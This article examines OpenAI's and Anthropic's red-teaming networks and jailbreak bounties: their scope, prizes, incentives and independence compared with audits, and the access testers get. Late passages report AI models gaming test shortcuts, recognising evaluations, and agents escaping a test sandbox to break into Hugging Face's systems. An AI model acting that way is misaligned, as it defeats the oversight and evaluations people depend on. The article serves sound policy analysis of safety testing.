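# Developer-run red-teaming networks and jailbreak bounties as external testing of AI models

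## What red-teaming networks and jailbreak bounties are

Companies that develop large AI models pay outsiders to attack those models, mainly in two ways. A *red-teaming network* is a standing pool of outside experts. The developer calls on them when it wants something examined and pays for their time. A *jailbreak bounty* is a prize program in which the developer sets a challenge, admits participants, and pays those who get the model to give help it should have refused. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has set up both. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run a series of jailbreak bounties since 2024.

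Both companies describe this work as external, which is true in the sense that the attackers are not on the staff. But the developer still organizes the whole exercise, which raises the question of whether it counts as external testing, and whether it counts as independent.

### The basic terms

*Red teaming* means making structured attempts to get a model to misbehave or reveal a dangerous ability, so that the developer can find and fix the flaw. Suppose a food company builds a recipe assistant and wants it to keep the ingredients of the house sauces secret. Before the launch, the company asks a dozen cooks to spend a week trying to get the ingredients out of it and writing down what works. This week of red teaming is a *campaign*, a single effort with a set scope.

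In practice, people use the term more broadly. In a footnote to its call for network members, OpenAI acknowledged that "red teaming" had come to include exploring what a model can do, stress-testing its protections, using other language models to generate attacks, and giving opinions on how serious a weakness is. OpenAI wanted clearer terms, partly to avoid "false assurances", but kept the old one for simplicity. The worry seems right, because "experts red-teamed this model" could mean that a chemist spent an afternoon finding out what the model knows or that a large group spent a month trying to break its defenses, and readers should draw very different conclusions from each.

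*Safeguards* are all the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. The sauce company can train its assistant to refuse, monitor conversations, and close the accounts of customers who keep prying. It can also add a *classifier*, a separate, smaller model that screens requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of a rule that allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Anthropic writes such rules in ordinary language, has Claude generate many sample requests and answers, some allowed and some forbidden, and trains the classifiers on them.

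Developers have to choose where to draw the line between requests they block and requests they allow. A stricter line blocks more harmless requests, while a looser one lets more dangerous requests through. In an early July 2026 post about Claude Fable 5, then one of its newest models, Anthropic described a "safety margin" of mostly harmless cybersecurity requests that its classifiers block so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic had made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

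A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. If one of the cooks finds a wording that makes the assistant list what is in the barbecue sauce, that wording is a jailbreak. If the same wording also works for the mustard sauce and all the others, it is a *universal jailbreak*. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because, as Anthropic explains in its Fable 5 post, a broad technique is more likely to cover every step when doing harm takes several.

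Nobody can try a technique on every harmful request, so each developer counts a jailbreak as "universal" if it passes a fixed test. Anthropic's first large bounty required detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and a public demonstration in February 2025 required eight. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) had ten questions, and its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had five. A developer's report that nobody found a universal jailbreak therefore applies only to the test it used.

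A *system card* is the report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and safeguards. In its system card, the food company might report that a dozen cooks tried for a week and got three sauces out of the assistant, and then describe what it changed afterwards. System cards are one of the main ways the public learns about red teaming, because OpenAI's network members work under non-disclosure agreements and OpenAI publishes many of the findings itself.

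### Why a jailbreak is not a software bug

The word "bounty" comes from computer security, where companies have long paid hackers to report flaws in their software. These *security bug bounties* cover ordinary software vulnerabilities, such as a web page that shows one customer another customer's invoices. An engineer can usually follow the reporter's steps to reproduce the leak, correct the code, and then repeat the steps to confirm the fix. OpenAI opened its security bug bounty in April 2023 through Bugcrowd, a platform that manages submissions and rewards (OpenAI, 2023). *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company raised the top payment in November 2026. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), the rules of its standing jailbreak bounty, directs reports of software vulnerabilities to a separate channel.

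Jailbreaks don't fit this routine well, partly because a model may answer the same prompt differently on different tries. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for AI-specific flaws. For cases where an attacker's text hijacks a user's AI agent, it asked only that the hijacking work at least half the time. That rate makes a solid finding for a language model, though it would be odd for a bug in a web page.

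People can disagree about whether a response counts as a jailbreak when it reveals only a small part of the restricted information and that part is already public. Anthropic had a dispute of this kind in June 2026, when a researcher presented text as harmful output from Fable 5. According to Kovacs in SecurityWeek, the company said that some of the text had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest was general information already available in public sources.

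Anthropic's answer to this vagueness was to propose a scale. Its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework has five bands, from "informational" to "critical", and adds up four scores:

- how far the technique takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- how many different offensive tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could get hold of it

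In one hypothetical case, someone jailbreaks a model into finding Log4Shell, a very serious software flaw, in December 2021, when it became public and, by assumption, no other tool could find it. That finding is grave. If the same thing happened today, when every scanner detects the flaw, the severity would be zero, although the model would have done exactly the same thing. Software bugs also have severity grades, and OpenAI's security bounty pays according to them, but a tester can establish that the invoice page leaks without a severity grade.

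Repairs are messier too. The US government put Fable 5 under export controls on June 12, 2026 (the date given in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), after researchers at Amazon had found a way around its safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops harmless coding requests more often than before. The fix therefore made the model less useful, and the 99 percent figure covers only the Amazon technique, not future attacks. In a post on access to Fable, Anthropic wrote that it suspects no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance and that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

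This may be why OpenAI leaves jailbreaks out of its public Safety Bug Bounty and handles them in private campaigns. OpenAI doesn't explain the exclusion, but it says it may reward other unlisted flaws if they come with "actionable, discrete remediation steps", a condition few jailbreaks could meet.

### How the programs developed

OpenAI brought in outside experts in 2022 to test DALL·E 2, its image generator, and from August of that year to test GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. In September 2023 it announced the OpenAI Red Teaming Network, which was meant to replace this kind of one-off recruitment before a big launch with a standing group it could call on at any stage of a model's development. It sought anthropologists, economists, lawyers and child safety specialists as well as chemists and computer scientists, and did not require experience with AI.

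Prizes for jailbreaks came later. When Anthropic announced its bounty on August 8, 2024, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) stated that no tech company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who find safety flaws in chatbot outputs. That was slightly too strong, because Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* mentions an earlier invite-only program, run through the bug-bounty platform HackerOne, that paid for safety problems in its released models. The August 2024 program added the chance to attack safeguards that Anthropic had not yet deployed. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced the same arrangement for an updated set of classifiers.

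OpenAI's biology bounties, by contrast, began with models the company had already deployed. In July 2025, it invited people to attack ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for the user. It also ran a bounty on GPT-5, described in OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025). After a further round on GPT-5.5, OpenAI (2026) turned the series into an ongoing private program that moves on to each new frontier model.

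| Date | Host | Program | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | OpenAI | Outside experts on DALL·E 2 | One-off |
| From August 2022 | OpenAI | Outside experts on GPT-4 (released in March 2023) | One-off |
| September 2023 | OpenAI | Red Teaming Network | Application round closed December 1, 2023 |
| Before August 2024 | Anthropic | Invite-only bounty on released models | Expanded in August 2024 |
| August 8, 2024 | Anthropic | Jailbreak bounty on unreleased safeguards | Ended; results out in February 2025 |
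| February 3–10, 2025 | Anthropic | Public jailbreak demonstration | Ended |
| Spring 2025 | Anthropic | Bounty on updated classifiers | Ended May 18, 2025 |
| May 22, 2025 | Anthropic | Bounty on Claude Opus 4 | Followed by an ongoing program |
| July 17, 2025 | OpenAI | Biology bounty, ChatGPT agent | Applications closed July 29, 2025 |
| September 5, 2025 | OpenAI | Biology bounty, GPT-5 | Applications closed September 15, 2025 |
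| March 16, 2026 (date of rules) | Anthropic | Model Safety Bug Bounty Program | Ongoing, by application |
| April 23, 2026 | OpenAI | Biology bounty, GPT-5.5 | Became the standing program; original testing period to July 27, 2026 |
| Early July 2026 | Anthropic | HackerOne program for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | Open at launch |
| July 9, 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI Bio Bounty Program | Ongoing, private |

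The subject matter narrowed over these years. A network member in 2023 might have examined bias, persuasion or legal advice. Anthropic's standing bounty focuses on detailed information about biological threats, and OpenAI also has a biology program. The main expansion since then has been Anthropic's cyber program. The public can therefore learn something from a bounty about a few catastrophic risks, but almost nothing about the rest of a model's behavior.

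### Four kinds of external testing

The label "external testing" also covers evaluations by outside organizations and audits. In an *evaluation by an outside organization*, a separate body examines the model with its own staff and methods. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute, does this type of work. Anthropic thanked it, along with the companies Haize Labs and Gray Swan, for red teaming prototypes of its classifiers. An *audit* checks the developer against a standard that somebody else has written. OpenAI drew this distinction when it set up its network, which it called a complement to "externally specified governance practices, such as third party audits".

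The four differ in who controls each step. The entries for evaluations and audits describe the usual arrangement, and individual contracts vary.

| | Chooses the testers | Pays them | Sets the questions | Judges the answers | Publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming network | Developer | Developer, for time | Developer, with the experts' advice | Developer | Developer |
| Jailbreak bounty | Developer, from applicants | Developer, for success | Developer | Developer | Developer |
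| Outside evaluation | The outside organization | A government, donors or the developer | The outside organization, within the access it gets | The outside organization | Either or both, by agreement |
| Audit | The audit firm | Usually the audited company | Whoever wrote the standard | The audit firm | Depends on the rules of the audit |

Some cases don't fit a single row of the table. Gray Swan has tested prototypes for Anthropic, and it also runs its own prize contest, the Arena, in which people try to jailbreak models from several leading companies. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) described the latest version in October 2026. The Arena may feel much like a developer's bounty to contestants, but its organizer is not the company whose model they are attacking.

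Money is a poor way to tell the four apart, since audit firms are generally paid by the company they audit and people still call their work independent. The last three columns matter more. The term *independent external testing* is useful only if it means testing by a body outside the developer, where the developer does not control which questions are asked, how results are judged, or what is published. Networks and bounties bring in outside skill and effort, and the participants may be honest and very good at breaking things, but the developer still controls all three by default. Control over judging matters a lot for jailbreaks, because the results depend heavily on what counts as one.

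How these programs are classified matters because developers have promised governments that they will let outsiders test their models. Anthropic said its 2024 bounty was in line with the voluntary commitments that the White House had announced and with the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. If a bounty counts as external testing, a developer can fulfill such a pledge with a program that it alone designs, judges and reports on.

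## How testers are chosen and paid

### Joining OpenAI's network

OpenAI took applications for its red-teaming network until December 1, 2023, and admitted people on a rolling basis. Admission did not guarantee work, because OpenAI picks testers for each campaign based on their fit for the project. It told applicants not to expect to test every new model, but said that even five hours in a year would be valuable. It promised to pay testers for their time but did not state an hourly rate.

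OpenAI listed seven criteria for testers. It wanted expertise in a relevant field, a passion for improving AI safety, fluency in more than one language, "no conflicts of interest", varied backgrounds, including underrepresented groups, and people from different parts of the world. OpenAI marked the seventh, technical ability, as "not required".

The criterion on conflicts of interest matters most for independence, and OpenAI didn't define it. A strict reading would leave few people eligible, since a virologist who studies AI risk may have a grant application that looks stronger if models turn out to be dangerous, and a security consultant may hope to sell OpenAI something next year. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that red teamers often have research interests or other stakes, and that early access to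 a model may give them an unfair advantage in research or business. It says this "needs addressing" but doesn't explain how OpenAI addresses it. Presumably the criterion excludes obvious cases, such as a competitor's employees, but that is a guess.

OpenAI chooses testers for each campaign according to what it wants to know. According to Ahmad and colleagues, staff usually set the first priorities because they have seen the early test results, and the outside testers can then broaden them. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the model's capacity to act on its own and seek power. The image generator DALL·E 3 needed different testers because misleading pictures and bias mattered more. This approach is sensible, but OpenAI's expectations partly determine what the testers can find, since a team of chemists, for example, is unlikely to notice that a model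 gives bad legal advice in Swahili.

The network may no longer take new members. In one version of the call, OpenAI wrote that it might reopen applications "in the near future". In November 2026, almost three years after the deadline, the page still listed applications as closed.

It is also hard to tell whether OpenAI still uses the people it admitted in 2023. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside laboratories that run their own evaluations, reviewers who check OpenAI's methods, and panels of subject-matter experts. For ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, one such panel tried biology scenarios on a version of the model that refuses nothing. The experts scored how much its guidance would help someone like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI distinguishes this from red teaming, which the post mentions without naming the network.

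In the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI names outside organizations such as Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. But when it describes the campaigns against the model's safeguards, it mentions only "expert red-teamers", without saying how many there were, how it chose them or what it paid them. In a September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also credits "internal and external jailbreak testing" without describing the testers there. They could be network members, bounty participants or a contractor's staff. ITPro reported that OpenAI planned to hire red-teaming organizations to test its systems, so at least some of this work may now go to firms.

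### Getting into a bounty

To join Anthropic's standing bounty, a researcher fills in a form and waits for an invitation on HackerOne. Under the March 2026 terms, Anthropic reviews applications as they arrive. Accepted researchers sign an NDA, open a Claude developer account with a HackerOne email alias, and receive the list of harmful biology questions that a jailbreak must get the model to answer. The terms don't list selection criteria. For its spring 2025 round, Anthropic (2025) sought experienced red teamers or people with "demonstrated expertise" in jailbreaking language models. It started with the previous year's participants and let new people apply. Anthropic said it kept the round invite-only so that it could respond to submissions promptly.

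OpenAI chose testers for its GPT-5 biology bounty by inviting "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" and reviewing new applications (*GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program*, 2025). It did the same for GPT-5.5. Applicants to the current program give their name, affiliation and experience. They need an existing ChatGPT account and must sign an NDA before joining a private bounty platform. OpenAI doesn't explain what the vetting involves.

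Neither company repeats the network's conflict-of-interest rule in these bounty terms. This probably matters less in a contest than in a campaign, because whether a jailbreak gets answers to the questions doesn't depend on who wrote it, while an expert's opinion that a model is safe is less reliable if the expert wants a job at OpenAI.

Developers have good reason to screen testers, because they are giving dangerous questions to strangers and letting them try to extract the answers. Ahmad and colleagues warn that red teaming can itself produce information that helps people misuse models. But screening also lets a developer turn away anyone, including a critic, without giving a reason. OpenAI handles jailbreaks only through its private campaigns, as Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) reported, so even a researcher who has already found a universal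 jailbreak has to get into a campaign before the find can earn a prize. Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 looks more open, since Anthropic invited security researchers to submit what they find, but it announced no reward.

### What the prizes are worth

Advertised rewards have risen since 2024. The table includes Anthropic's public demonstration of February 2025, with payout figures from HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

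| Date | Program | Reward for a universal jailbreak | Other rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic, prototype classifiers | Up to $15,000 | |
| February 2025 | Anthropic, public demonstration (HackerOne) | Part of $55,000 shared by four teams | The same $55,000 also covered less general jailbreaks |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, updated classifiers | Up to $25,000 | |
| August 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | $25,000 for the first | $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions with several jailbreaks; smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |
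| March 2026 | Anthropic, standing program | Up to $35,000 for each new one | |
| April 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | $25,000 for the first | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |
| July 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | $50,000 | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |

These sums are small relative to the hours testers put in. In Anthropic's 2024 bounty, 183 people spent a total of more than 3,000 hours, by Anthropic's estimate. If exactly one of them had won the full $15,000, the prize would have averaged at most $5 per hour worked by the whole group. OpenAI's current $50,000 would average about $17 an hour for the same effort.

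The bounty also looks like a poor return on an individual participant's time. Participants spent about 16 hours each on average. Someone who could earn $100 an hour elsewhere would give up about $1,600 and need roughly an 11 percent chance of winning the $15,000 to break even. With one winner among 183 participants, the average chance was about half a percent.

Averages are misleading here because the best jailbreakers have far better odds than everyone else. Some programs also allow more than one winner. Participants may want things other than money, such as early access to a new system or a line on a résumé (Anthropic lets them disclose that they took part). But for an ordinary participant who needs to be paid for the work, entering isn't worth it.

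OpenAI also runs a security bug bounty, which pays for software flaws. Pogorelec reported in November 2026 that a critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn a base payment of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000 before bonuses. The $50,000 reward for a universal jailbreak is therefore more than the security program pays for most critical flaws. However, the security program also has reward ranges for medium and high-severity flaws, a multiplier for good reports, and a five-tier loyalty scheme. A biology tester who gets four answers out of five may receive a smaller award, but only at OpenAI's discretion.

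### What each kind of payment encourages

If the sauce company pays its cooks by the day, they can try odd ideas and write down near misses, because they earn the same whether or not an idea works. But the company also decides whether to hire them again, so a cook who thinks it should delay the launch may hesitate to say so in the report.

Under a jailbreak bounty, testers don't have to please the developer to be paid. A tester who gets the model to answer every forbidden question wins the prize, even if the developer's managers find the result annoying. But a tester who gets answers to only some of the questions has little reason to write a careful report about them, and many skilled testers won't take part because they don't expect to win.

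Testers who want to be invited back may be tempted to soften their reports, especially if much of their income depends on the work. OpenAI suggested that members might give as little as five to ten hours a year, which would earn an established chemist only a small part of their income. It also promised to emphasize "new perspectives" in later campaigns, so even members who please the company may not be invited again. A small firm that sells red teaming to a handful of AI companies could lose a large part of its revenue if one customer left. These incentives suggest that a move from individual experts to specialist firms would make repeat business a bigger concern, though this argument doesn't rest on a known case of a tester softening a report.

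In its GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 rounds, OpenAI offered the full reward only for the first universal jailbreak, which encourages testers to hurry and gives them little reason to look for a second technique once somebody has won. (OpenAI dropped the word "first" when it announced the $50,000 reward.) Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. This seems the better design if the aim is to learn how many vulnerabilities there are, although it could cost Anthropic more.

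### The comparison with auditors

Being paid by the developer does not by itself end a tester's independence. Companies also pay their own auditors, and investors rely on those audits because other rules protect the auditor's judgment.

In the United States, for example, a committee of independent directors appoints a listed company's auditor, so managers can't pick a friendlier firm to examine their accounts. The lead partner must rotate off the audit after five years. The fee may not depend on what the auditor concludes. Investors can sue over a bad audit, and a regulator inspects the audit firm's work. An auditor who finds illegal acts must report them to the company's board, and if the board fails to deal with a serious case, the matter must go to the securities regulator.

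These protections exist because payment puts pressure on auditors' judgment, but they don't make auditors incorruptible. Congress tightened the rules in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned large consulting fees from it.

| Protection | Auditor of a US listed company | OpenAI's network | Jailbreak bounties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | By independent directors | By OpenAI, separately for each campaign | By the developer, from applicants and invitees |
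| Fee | May not depend on the conclusion | For time | Depends on success |
| Liability to outsiders for careless work | Yes | None in the published call | None in the published terms |
| Professional rules | License, ethics code and inspections | "No conflicts of interest", undefined | None in the published terms |
| Duty to report to an outside authority | For serious illegal acts that the board fails to address | None in the published call; members work under an NDA | None in the published terms; participants sign an NDA |

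Pay is the programs' strongest point. Network members earn the same for an hour of testing whatever they find. In its 2025 post on outside assessments, OpenAI promised that assessors' pay never depends on their results, and said that some assessors decline payment.

Bounties break the rule that an auditor's pay must not depend on the result, because bounty hunters are paid only if they find a problem. This incentive is useful because it rewards finding problems, whereas an auditor who got a bonus for approving the accounts would have a reason to overlook them. Bounty hunters do have a reason to exaggerate their findings, but the developer has a strong reason to check for that.

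The programs offer very little on everything else in the table. A tester has no fixed term, no professional body to appeal to and no outside authority to inform if the developer ignores a serious finding. These gaps are therefore a bigger concern than the pay. An unpaid volunteer whom OpenAI chose for each campaign, and who answered only to OpenAI, would be hardly more independent than a paid one. Ahmad and colleagues partly agree, writing that red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds" and practices that make someone accountable for the risks it uncovers.

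### Who takes part, and what the work is like

The entry rules favor people the developers already know. Anthropic began its spring 2025 round with the previous year's participants, and OpenAI sends invitations to its vetted list. That saves time and lowers the risk of admitting somebody dangerous, but people who have attacked the same kind of safeguard before may well repeat the same kinds of attack. OpenAI also requires an existing ChatGPT account, which makes entry harder for people in countries where it doesn't offer ChatGPT. Even talented people will stay away from the bounties if they can't afford weeks of probably unpaid work.

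A small circle of specialists may be good enough for questions about pathogens. Relying on one is a bigger weakness when testing whether a model insults or stereotypes people, because the people targeted may notice things that nobody else does. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) deals with testers from stereotyped groups and calls for risk assessments that respect participants' identities and working conditions. Ahmad and colleagues consider psychological harm especially concerning for testers from marginalized groups.

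Much of the evidence about this harm comes from content moderators, who review posts and images for online platforms. According to *Dark and Bright Side*, studies of moderators who review child sexual abuse material have found symptoms resembling post-traumatic stress at levels comparable to those of emergency responders. Red teaming may be worse in one respect, because testers help create the disturbing material. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) describes how they play a role, draw the model into producing something disturbing, document it, and start again. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) adds that a tester may first have to study a hate group to imitate its members. It also found little empirical research on how this work affects people, and *Dark and Bright Side* still described the research as limited in 2026. The comparison with moderators is plausible, but their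 rates of illness can't be assumed to apply to red teamers.

In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red teaming in organizations, testers consistently reported that their institutions didn't acknowledge the psychological toll. One felt partly responsible for the mental harm to colleagues. Another described managers gradually moving the testing of AI pornography from men to women, on the grounds that the work could affect the men's physical health. The interviews can't show how common such treatment is, but they do show that how an employer assigns the work can determine which testers are harmed.

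Conditions also depend on the type of contract. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024) predicts that hazards will vary widely between working arrangements, and cites Anthropic's use of crowd workers to provoke harmful content as one example of AI red teaming. *When Testing AI Tests Us* notes that many red teamers are not full-time employees and so may lack benefits that cover mental health care. Members of OpenAI's network, who work only a few hours a year, are not full-time employees either, although many presumably have coverage through another job.

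Most of these findings apply better to some campaigns than to others. A network member who tests a model for child safety sees much the same material as a content moderator. A bounty participant who asks about pathogens mostly sees laboratory procedures, which are dangerous to publish but probably distress few people, and the participant can stop at any time. A more likely hardship for that participant is working for several weekends without earning a bounty.

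Ahmad and colleagues call mental health resources, fair compensation and informed consent "crucial", and suggest that automated red teaming could reduce the time people spend looking at harmful content. In its 2023 call, OpenAI promised compensation but offered no mental health support. Neither company offers such support in the published terms of its biology bounties.

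## What testers are asked to find, and the access they get

Testers' findings depend on what the developer asks them to look for and which version of the model it lets them use. OpenAI's red-teaming campaigns can leave both fairly open. The jailbreak bounties set one narrow task, and most now have participants try it on a finished product.

### How OpenAI plans a campaign

Ahmad and colleagues describe a campaign in four steps. OpenAI chooses the testers and the threats they should consider, selects the version of the model they will use, gives them an interface and instructions, and then sorts their findings and turns some into repeatable tests.

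The choice of threats starts with the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For the sauce company's recipe assistant, one risk might be that a rival manufacturer poses as a customer and obtains the mustard recipe. OpenAI might ask whether a language model makes dangerous scientific work faster, cheaper or possible for people with less training. Ahmad and colleagues also list questions about medicine, law, elections, privacy and the use of outside tools. They call these questions illustrative and want red teamers to help shape them.

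Testers have the most influence at this stage, because they can add to OpenAI's initial priorities. For example, a lawyer who joins to look for bad legal advice could notice that the model also invents court cases, and the campaign could then test for that too. OpenAI, however, chooses which version of the model they test.

OpenAI's instructions can also widen or narrow the search. The company decides how much to tell testers about the model's known strengths and weaknesses, its existing safeguards and the risks that matter most. When it wants to discover new risks, it often gives open-ended instructions. In more structured campaigns, it may specify the subject, the kind of attacker to imagine and the format of the report.

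The interface also affects what testers find. With an API (a connection that lets a tester's own software send requests to the model), a programmer can try thousands of variations of a prompt overnight. Testing through the ordinary product shows what customers would experience. OpenAI has also used a feedback platform that displays several answers side by side and asks set questions, which makes comparison easier but steers testers toward particular tasks. Testers usually record the prompt and the answer, name the type of risk, rate its severity and explain the rating.

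OpenAI's staff then decide which findings break an existing policy and, if none applies, whether to write a new one. One such finding, from tests of spoken conversations with GPT-4o, was that the model sometimes produced unintended imitations of the user's voice. This is a good argument for open-ended campaigns, because hardly anyone would have thought to list that behavior for testing.

### The bounties' narrower task

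In its GPT-5 bounty, OpenAI asked for a single prompt that would get the model to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. The prompt had to work in a new chat without triggering OpenAI's moderation. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI kept these conditions but cut the list to five questions and limited the bounty to Codex Desktop, an app for its coding agent.

Under these conditions, a set of prompts tailored to individual questions doesn't count as a universal jailbreak, although a patient attacker could still use it. A jailbreak that works on GPT-5.5 only in the ordinary ChatGPT app is also out of scope. The moderation condition is easier to defend, because a technique that triggers moderation gives OpenAI a chance to intervene before the attacker has learned much.

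The two rounds can't show whether the safeguards got stronger between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, because OpenAI cut the number of questions from ten to five and keeps the questions private. If the questions were equally hard, the shorter test would be easier. A technique that works on each question 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, would work on all five about 33 percent of the time and on all ten about 11 percent of the time. The gap would be smaller in practice, since a technique that works on one question probably works on similar ones. But five very hard questions could make a tougher test than ten moderate ones.

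Anthropic similarly asks testers for jailbreaks that work across its private set of biology questions and draw out highly specific information. The scope was wider in August 2024, when Anthropic offered rewards for jailbreaks that exposed weaknesses in high-risk areas including cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic also uses its standing program to check whether its monitoring detects attacks, so even failed attempts may be useful. Another aim is to give people a legitimate place to report jailbreaks already circulating in public.

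Both companies have good reason to keep their questions secret, since a published list would show people which pieces of dangerous knowledge matter most. But because of the secrecy, outsiders can't tell whether the questions are difficult or cover the most important steps toward a weapon.

OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty leaves jailbreaks to the company's private campaigns. Instead, according to OpenAI, it covers three groups of problems:

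- AI agents that harm people, for example because an attacker's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak private data
- outputs that reveal OpenAI's proprietary information, including information about how its models reason
- ways around account controls, such as evading a ban or defeating the checks that keep out automated users

Infosecurity Magazine explains that flaws letting someone use features or data beyond their permissions belong in the separate security program. OpenAI also rules out jailbreaks that only make a model rude or get it to repeat what anyone can find with a search engine. Neither the safety program nor the biology bounty pays for getting ChatGPT to swear at users.

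The public program accepts reports of a released agent doing something harmful on its own, provided the harm is plausible and material, while the biology bounty has no category for such reports.

### What a jailbreak bounty can't measure

A jailbreak bounty tests safeguards against misuse. Several other questions matter at least as much for safety and need different tests. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates claims about what a model can do from claims about how well its safeguards hold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, likewise treats capability assessment and safeguard assessment as two stages in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025).

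Suppose the sauce company's cooks fail to get the mustard recipe out of the assistant. The assistant may have the recipe and refuse to share it, or it may not have it. The company needs to find out which, because an assistant that has the recipe becomes a problem as soon as somebody gets past the refusals. Similarly, if testers fail to win a biology bounty, the developer learns nothing about how much the model could help someone build a weapon without its safeguards. The developer learns only a little more if they succeed, since a model can answer five questions well and still be of limited use to a novice in a laboratory.

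Measuring capability takes a deliberate effort to get the best performance out of a model. OpenAI cites a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in which allowing 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model processes) instead of 10 million improved performance by up to 59 percent. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so that score was a lower bound. Tests can also overstate capability. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI models can complete, first estimated roughly 13 hours for GPT-5.4. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests.

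Bounties also can't reveal whether a model deceives its testers, because participants try to trick the model and nobody checks whether it is hiding something. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, tested GPT-5.5 for this. It created a situation in which the model understood that a high score might lead its developers to remove the tested ability or block the model's release. The model still answered correctly, which is reassuring. But in 52 percent of those samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs, not apparent from the answers alone, that it recognized a test. None of the comparison samples showed signs that strong.

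Some of the most serious behavior doesn't involve a customer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This didn't require anyone to jailbreak a public product, so a bounty on the finished product could have gone perfectly without revealing the problem.

Even as a test of safeguards, a bounty covers only some attackers. OpenAI argues that a test should match the strongest attack the relevant adversary could credibly carry out, including any software the adversary would build. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, its experts used Codex to help build such software and found a universal jailbreak that worked across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's biology bounty, by contrast, is for one prompt in a clean chat. If nobody wins, that is evidence that simple attacks of this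 form don't work, but much weaker evidence that a well-equipped team would fail. OpenAI also makes the fair point that a test with too large a budget can exaggerate how likely or severe a problem is.

### Four levels of access

Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four versions of a model that OpenAI might give to red teamers. Each has a cost.

| What testers use | What they can learn | The drawback |
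|---|---|---|
| An early version without safeguards | What new abilities are emerging, in time for the first rounds of safety training | It is harder to use, may understate the final model's abilities, and doesn't show how safe the product will be |
| An unreleased version with some safeguards | Whether trained refusals hold, and what later training has added to the model's abilities | Customers will get different protections |
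| An unreleased version with safeguards in the model and around it | Whether some of the outer protections work | It may lack account enforcement and the systems that detect and respond to misuse |
| The released product | How the whole system works, including monitoring, enforcement and connected tools | The public already has access |

The dilemma is mostly about when to test. Early tests leave OpenAI the most room to change the model, but the results may be out of date by launch. Tests of the released product are the most realistic, but they come too late to prevent the first harms. A developer that wants both kinds of information has to test before and after release.

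Ahmad and colleagues consider the four versions adequate for assessing risks relevant to deployment, though they acknowledge that deeper access might help with research into a model's inner workings and with a thorough search for its capabilities. Their view is reasonable for risks from what customers will do with a product, but less convincing for risks that arise before release, as the Hugging Face break-in shows.

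Another set of terms describes how much of a model's internals a tester can see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines *black-box* access as sending requests and reading the outputs, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. *Grey-box* access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and may allow some further training of the model. *White-box* access gives a full view of the internal calculations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds *outside-the-box* access, which covers resources beyond the model.

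By this measure, testers normally have black-box access to all four of OpenAI's versions. A tester might get a model without safeguards and still see only its output.

### What bounty participants get

In Anthropic's 2024 and spring 2025 bounties, participants attacked classifiers that the company had not yet released. In the 2025 round, Anthropic put the new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that was already public. Testing a classifier before release lets the developer change it before anyone depends on it.

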